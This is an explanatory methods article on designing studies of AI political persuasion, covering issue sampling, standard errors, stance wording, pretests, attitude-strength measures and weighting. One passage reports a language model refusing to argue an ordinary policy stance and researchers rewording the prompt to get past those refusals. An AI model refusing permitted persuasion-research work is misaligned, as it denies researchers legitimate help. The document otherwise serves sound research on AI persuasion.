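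Kalla's stealth chatbot could discuss its subject only when the subject came up, but a campaign can start the conversation. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns were trying out AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. A campaign that contacts voters also chooses the subject, and it will prefer subjects on which it expects to win people over. Studies of persuadable issues may therefore be closer to what voters would encounter than studies of randomly sampled policies would be.

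*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used eight issues, each tied to a real UK petition and the organization behind it. About a fifth of participants had a neutral conversation, and the rest talked to an AI that argued for the petition or its sponsor. The set is small, but a real organization had thought each issue worth campaigning on. There is no such evidence for a stance that GPT-4o wrote to fill a gap in a list.

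The reply has limits, because voters can ignore a text message or stop answering, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two rounds before they could leave. Reaching people also costs money, even if the AI itself is cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48–$75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

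Choosing a good issue also doesn't determine how people vote. A party might find that its AI moves people 14 points on a proposal about bus fares, but few of them will change their vote over bus fares. The other side can respond with its own AI on issues that favor it. A campaign that tests fifty issues and runs on the one with the largest measured effect will also be subject to the winner's curse, as researchers are, so it should expect a smaller effect in the real campaign than in the test.

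How freely a campaign can choose its issues depends on the contest. A candidate can talk about housing and avoid immigration, so a forecast needs to cover the issues the candidate would pick. Supporters of a ballot measure have to campaign on that measure, so the most useful experiment for them tests it directly, even if researchers can learn almost nothing from it about AI persuasion elsewhere.

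## How to build a balanced issue set

A researcher who wants to know how persuasive AI is on political issues in general can test only some of them, and the result applies to the rest only if the tested issues resemble them. A campaign can avoid this problem by testing the issue it will run on.

### Issues are a sample too

Two issues are too few to support conclusions about politics, just as two people are too few to support conclusions about voters, but the first mistake is easier to make. Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that a study needs "stimulus sampling", which means using several examples of the category it is about, whenever those examples could differ from one another.

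In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny show how ignoring variation among stimuli biases the statistics. One of their examples is research in which people react to photographs of particular Black and White individuals. The researchers want to learn about reactions to the two groups, but other photographs might have produced other results. Researchers who ignore this can mistake a quirk of the photographs for a difference between the groups. Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommend a mixed model that treats both participants and photographs as random samples. In a persuasion experiment, the issues take the place of the photographs.

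Political scientists call the same idea "topic sampling". Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether the US Supreme Court can move public opinion but can test this only on a particular subject, such as affirmative action. They recommend listing the possible topics, drawing about 25 to 50 at random, running the same experiment on each and analyzing the results together in a hierarchical model (also called a mixed model).

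In *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, Clifford and Rainey (2023) also tried the model on four collections of topics whose true effects they knew. The average effect was 0.36 in all four, but the standard deviation between topics ranged from 0 to 0.72. The model estimated each standard deviation to within 0.06. A study of one topic could not have distinguished the four collections. They therefore advise researchers to report the average effect, how much effects vary between topics, and the effect for each topic.

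### How many issues are enough?

Suppose a researcher draws K issues at random and divides N people equally between treatment and control. The estimated average effect can be wrong because of the issues drawn or because of the people who took part.

If true effects have a standard deviation of τ between issues, the average of K of them has a variance of τ²/K. Each group contains N/2 people. If their ratings have a standard deviation of σ after adjusting for first ratings, each group's average has a variance of 2σ²/N, and the difference between the groups has twice that. Adding the two sources of error gives:

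*squared standard error ≈ τ²/K + 4σ²/N*

The table uses τ = 4 and σ = 17. This σ is realistic, since the corresponding figure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* was 19.4.

| Number of issues | Standard error with 2,000 people | With 20,000 people | With unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 24 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

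Increasing a two-issue study from 2,000 participants to 20,000 barely changes its standard error, because nearly all the error comes from having only two issues. A study with ten issues and 200 participants would have a standard error of 2.7 points, slightly lower than a two-issue study could reach with any number of participants.

The two-issue study will look much more precise than this if its analysis ignores the variation between issues. With 2,000 people, the researcher would report a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval would contain the true average across issues only 39% of the time. With 20,000 people, the interval would be narrower and would contain that average only 13% of the time. The larger study measures persuasion on its two issues very precisely, but its interval is valid only for claims about those issues.

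Two issues also provide almost no information about τ. A 95% confidence interval normally extends about two standard errors either way, but a researcher who estimates the variation from two issues must extend it 12.7 standard errors. With 24 issues, the figure is 2.1.

Comparing kinds of issues takes more issues and more people than estimating the overall average effect. If half the issues are salient and half are obscure, the difference between their average effects has twice the standard error of the overall average. Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and effects still have a standard deviation of 4 points within each kind. The study then needs about 2,200 people with 60 issues, or about 8,900 with 24.

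Rainey and Clifford suggest recruiting 20% to 50% more people when moving from one issue to many. Under the assumptions in the table, 1,000 people on one issue give a standard error of 1.1 points for that issue alone. Spreading 1,500 people over 50 issues gives a standard error of 1.0 points for the average across all 50, which is a much more useful estimate.

### State the population and list the candidates

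The researcher should first write down which issues the claim is about, such as "policies that Congress could enact and that a national poll has asked about in the past two years". Without this, nobody can say whether an issue is missing from the set or doesn't belong in it. Any filter also changes which issues the claim covers, as when Hackenburg and colleagues removed topics about named people.

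Every source of candidate issues leaves something out. Pollsters ask mostly about subjects already in the news. Legislative bills include many technical proposals that the public has never heard of, and party platforms favor issues the party wants to campaign on. Combining the three gives better coverage, but the researcher then has to merge duplicates, because a proposal that appears in five polls would otherwise be five times as likely to be selected as one that appears once.

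### Classify the issues, then draw at random

A simple random draw of 24 issues could easily miss the few that dominate elections. Sorting the candidates into classes and drawing from each class prevents this. The researcher can measure each property before anyone talks to an AI:

- salience, from the share of people who name the issue among the country's most important problems, or from the number of news stories about it;
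- polarization, from the gap between the parties' average ratings;
- baseline support, from the average rating among everyone;
- policy area, from a fixed list such as health, taxation and defense.

Using all four properties would create too many classes, since three levels of salience, two of polarization, three of baseline support and 15 policy areas make 270. It is more practical to build the grid from the two properties the study is mainly about and use a simple rule for the others, such as allowing no more than two issues from the same policy area in any class.

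Researchers have to classify each issue's salience before they see the results. Otherwise, a researcher who knows that the AI did badly on an issue may be tempted to classify it as salient.

Within each class, software should pick the issues at random. A person choosing by hand may favor issues that are interesting to discuss, which are probably also the ones with the most to say about them. A random draw can still be unrepresentative, but the estimates will be neither too high nor too low on average across all the samples that could have been drawn, according to a sampling guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who study governance.

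The researcher should publish the candidate list and the rule for drawing issues from it. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use a new but comparable set of stimuli, often a larger one. Another team can draw a comparable set only if it knows how the original was drawn.

Properties outside the grid, such as how much evidence an AI can draw on, may also matter. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the chatbot made between 69 and 487 checkable claims per issue, with about 25 participants on each. Chance and conversation length explain some of that range, but some issues probably offer an AI more evidence than others. Counting the claims in test conversations would let a researcher check whether the AI persuades less on salient issues because people's views are firm or because it has less evidence to present.

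### Write each stance in both directions

To keep the effect of the issue separate from the effect of the side, the AI should argue both sides of every issue, each with a random share of the participants. A matched pair differs only in its direction:

- "The federal government should limit yearly rent increases to 3%."
- "The federal government should not limit yearly rent increases to 3%."

An opposing stance such as "Landlords should be free to charge a fair rent" would be a poor match because it omits the figure and adds a reason. All participants should rate the same statement, whichever side the AI takes, so their ratings are comparable.

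Small changes in wording can shift ratings by several points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked the same 1,500 people three questions about their assigned policy before the conversation. Support averaged 47 out of 100 when people were asked whether they opposed or supported the policy. When they rated the statement that it "would be a bad idea", the reverse-scored average was 53. Averaging several questions, some worded positively and some negatively, makes the result less dependent on any one phrasing.

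Having the AI argue both sides also reduces the distortion from ceiling effects, because support for a popular stance has little room to rise but plenty of room to fall.

Having the AI argue both sides also keeps noise in the control group from affecting the average shift toward the AI's side, because that average is half the gap between people who heard arguments for the stance and people who heard arguments against it. The researcher still needs a control group to find out whether one side was more persuasive than the other.

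### Pretest the stances and the AI

A pretest on separate participants shows whether people understand each stance and whether its poll-based classification is right. The pretest can be small. If 300 people each rate 16 of 48 stances, every stance gets 100 ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, average support has a standard error of 2.5 points, enough to distinguish a stance at 35 from one at 50. If the raters are split equally between two parties, the difference in average support between the parties has a standard error of 5 points, so the pretest can confirm a wide partisan divide but not a narrow one.

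Testing 48 stances for a 24-issue set leaves a spare for each. Researchers should draw the spares at random from the same classes and decide beforehand what would disqualify a stance, such as more than a tenth of people misunderstanding it. They should not drop a stance because it has low persuasiveness, since the average would then exclude the issues on which people are hard to persuade.

The AI also needs to be tested for refusals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr generated five opening messages for each stance and ten for any that caused trouble. They reworded the one stance that GPT-5.6 often refused, but the model still declined to argue in the opening message of five of the 1,500 real conversations. Five test runs will miss many occasional refusals. A model that refuses a stance one time in ten has a 59% chance of arguing it in all five runs, but only a 12% chance of arguing it in all of 20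 runs.

The test should cover every model in the study and both sides of each issue. It should continue past the opening message, since a model may start arguing and then switch to a neutral summary. If researchers change the wording because a model refuses, they should make the same change for the opposing stance. If a model still won't argue one side, they can keep the issue and report the refusals, or replace the issue for every model. Dropping it only for the model that refused would leave the models with different issue sets.

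### Assign the issue before the treatment

Software should assign each participant an issue at random, collect their rating and other answers about it, and only then assign them to talk to a persuasive AI or not. Because issues are assigned at random, the people who discuss immigration resemble the people who discuss ballast water. If participants chose their own issues, the immigration group would contain more people who care about immigration, and a smaller effect in that group could be due to the people or to the issue.

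The ratio of treatment to control participants should be the same on every issue. Otherwise, drift in ratings on issues with many control participants could distort the overall comparison.

### Measuring attitude strength

Importance, certainty and knowledge are separate components of attitude strength, so each needs its own question. For the rent cap, a researcher could ask:

| What it measures | Question | Answers |
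|---|---|---|
| Personal importance | How important is the issue of rent caps to you personally? | 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely) |
| Certainty | How certain are you of your opinion on rent caps? | 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely) |
| Felt knowledge | How much do you feel you know about rent caps? | 0 (nothing) to 100 (a great deal) |
| Tested knowledge | Does any US state currently limit yearly rent increases? | Yes, no, don't know |
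| Familiarity | Before today, how often had you heard or read arguments about rent caps? | Never to very often |

The importance question says "to you personally" because people may otherwise rate how important the issue is to the country. One factual question is a crude test of knowledge, so three or four would be better. The familiarity question helps distinguish people who are committed to their view from people who have only heard the arguments before. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded participants' confidence in their attitude, the importance of the issue and their political knowledge, but people who know a lot about politics may still know nothing about a specific issue such as ballast water.

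Asking these questions just before the conversation may affect the conversation itself. A person who has just rated the importance of rent caps at 90 may feel obliged to defend their view. The comparison with the control group is still fair because both groups answer the same questions, but the result then applies to people who have just thought about how much they care about the issue.

Asking about certainty after treatment creates a worse problem. If the AI makes the people it persuades less certain, they will be overrepresented among treated participants who report low certainty. Uncertain people will then seem easier to persuade, even if prior certainty made no difference.

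The best solution is to ask about prior attitudes in a separate survey at least a week earlier, among questions about several other issues, though some people won't return for the conversation. A cheaper option is to ask a random half of participants beforehand and compare the AI's effect in the two halves. With 2,000 people, that comparison has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it would reliably detect only a difference of 4 points or more.

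### Testing whether strength matters

Researchers often split participants at the median importance rating and compare the AI's effect in the two groups. If the median is 43, this puts people with ratings of 42 and 44 in different groups and people with ratings of 44 and 95 in the same one. When ratings follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with importance, the split loses as much information as discarding 36% of the participants.

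It is better to keep the full importance ratings and estimate how the effect changes along the scale. With 2,000 people and σ = 17, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that changes by 2.1 points per standard deviation of importance. The researcher should also estimate the effect in several bands of importance, or fit a curve, because people in the middle may respond most or least. The model should also let the effect vary with the initial attitude rating. People who care a lot often hold more extreme views, and the room they have left to move on the attitude scale could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of importance.

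In a study with many issues, importance can vary between issues and between people discussing the same issue. The analysis should keep these apart:

*effect of the AI = b + d₁ × (person's importance − issue's average importance) + d₂ × (issue's average importance)*

Suppose the AI moves people 12 points on issues with an average importance of 30 and 6 points on issues with an average importance of 60, but moves everyone discussing the same issue equally far. Then *d₂* is −0.2 and *d₁* is zero. A single coefficient for importance would mix the difference between issues with the lack of difference within them, and would not describe either accurately.

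Education researchers face the same problem when they combine studies. *Equity-related moderator analysis in syntheses of dependent effect sizes* distinguishes direct evidence, which compares participants within a study, from contextual evidence, which compares studies with different participants. Most of the projects it reviewed did not separate the two.

The more moderators a researcher tests, the more likely one is to look important by chance. Three independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real effects. Many reported differences in treatment effects have turned out to be false, impossible to replicate or exaggerated, according to *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025). Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing one main measure of attitude strength in advance and labelling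 the others exploratory.

### Letting participants name the issue

A researcher can also ask each participant which issue matters most to them and have the AI argue about that, as *Confronting core issues* did. This is the most direct way to study firm attitudes, and it includes issues that a preset list would miss. But a language model has to write each stance during the study, so the stances can't be pretested, and different people choose each issue.

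A combined design avoids part of this problem. Each participant picks their most important issue from the study's list. Software then randomly assigns half of the participants to discuss the issue they picked and half to discuss another issue drawn from the list, with a separate control group for each half. Comparing the halves shows how much less the AI persuades people on their top issue. Comparing people who picked an issue with people who were assigned the same issue holds the issue constant but not the people. Neither comparison isolates the effect of importance, but a pattern that appears in both would be harder to attribute to the issue or the participants alone.

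### What "balanced" can mean

A balanced issue set could have equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning stances, equal baseline support on both sides, or equal numbers of salient and obscure issues. These goals can conflict. Suppose the left-leaning stances on a candidate list have average support of 60 and the right-leaning ones 45. Drawing equal numbers at random leaves the AI with more room to raise support for the right-leaning stances. Matching both sides at about 52 removes that difference, but it requires left-leaning stances that are less popular, and right-leaning stances that are more popular, than is typical for their side.

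Arguing both sides of every issue resolves much of this conflict, because each issue on which the parties disagree then contributes a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument. Researchers must still decide how many salient issues to include. If only a sixth of the candidate issues are salient, a set that is half salient will overrepresent them, while a set that matches the candidate list will contain too few to measure well. Researchers usually draw equal numbers of issues from each class so that they can estimate the effect in every class, then reweight the results to match the mix of issues the claim covers.

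### A 24-issue example

Suppose a researcher wants to study policies that Congress could enact. The researcher collects stances from polls, bills and party platforms and merges duplicates, which leaves 600. The researcher then sorts these into four classes by salience and polarization and draws six from each class. The stances and classes below are invented, and real polls might place some of the stances differently.

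| | More polarized | Less polarized |
|---|---|---|
| High salience | Ban assault weapons; raise the top income tax rate; cancel some student debt; extend the border wall; expand drilling on federal land; end birthright citizenship | Raise the retirement age; ban phones in public schools; ban online sports betting; cap credit card interest; require a year of national service; build more nuclear plants |
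| Low salience | Make Washington, DC, a state; increase funding for public broadcasting; let unions form without a secret ballot; abolish the estate tax; deregulate gun silencers; privatize air traffic control | Tighten rules on ballast water; make daylight saving time permanent; end Saturday mail delivery; use metric road signs; guarantee a right to repair farm equipment; label irradiated food |

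Each polarized class has three stances from the left and three from the right. The study recruits 3,600 people, or 150 per issue. On each issue, 50 talk to an AI that argues for the stance, 50 talk to one that argues against it, and 50 are in the control group.

The researcher then averages the shift toward the AI's side within each class and weights these averages in two separate ways, by each class's share of the candidate list and by its share of people's political conversations. The conversation shares would have to come from a separate survey.

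| Class | Stances on the list | Average effect | Weight by list | Weight by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High salience, more polarized | 40 | 4 points | 7% | 60% |
| High salience, less polarized | 60 | 9 | 10% | 20% |
| Low salience, more polarized | 140 | 8 | 23% | 15% |
| Low salience, less polarized | 360 | 14 | 60% | 5% |
| **Weighted average** | | | **11.4 points** | **6.1 points** |

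Weighting the same data in two ways gives an average effect of 11.4 points for a typical policy on the list and 6.1 points for a typical political conversation. The plain average of the 24 issues, 8.75 points, matches neither because the researcher chose classes of equal size for convenience. If true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points within each class, both weighted averages have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 5.3-point gap between them is far too large to be noise.

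Reweighting works only for classes of issues that the study includes. If the researcher had left out the six salient, polarized issues because people rarely change their minds about them, the other three classes would have given a conversation-weighted average of 9.3 points instead of 6.1, and the researcher could not have detected the error from the data.
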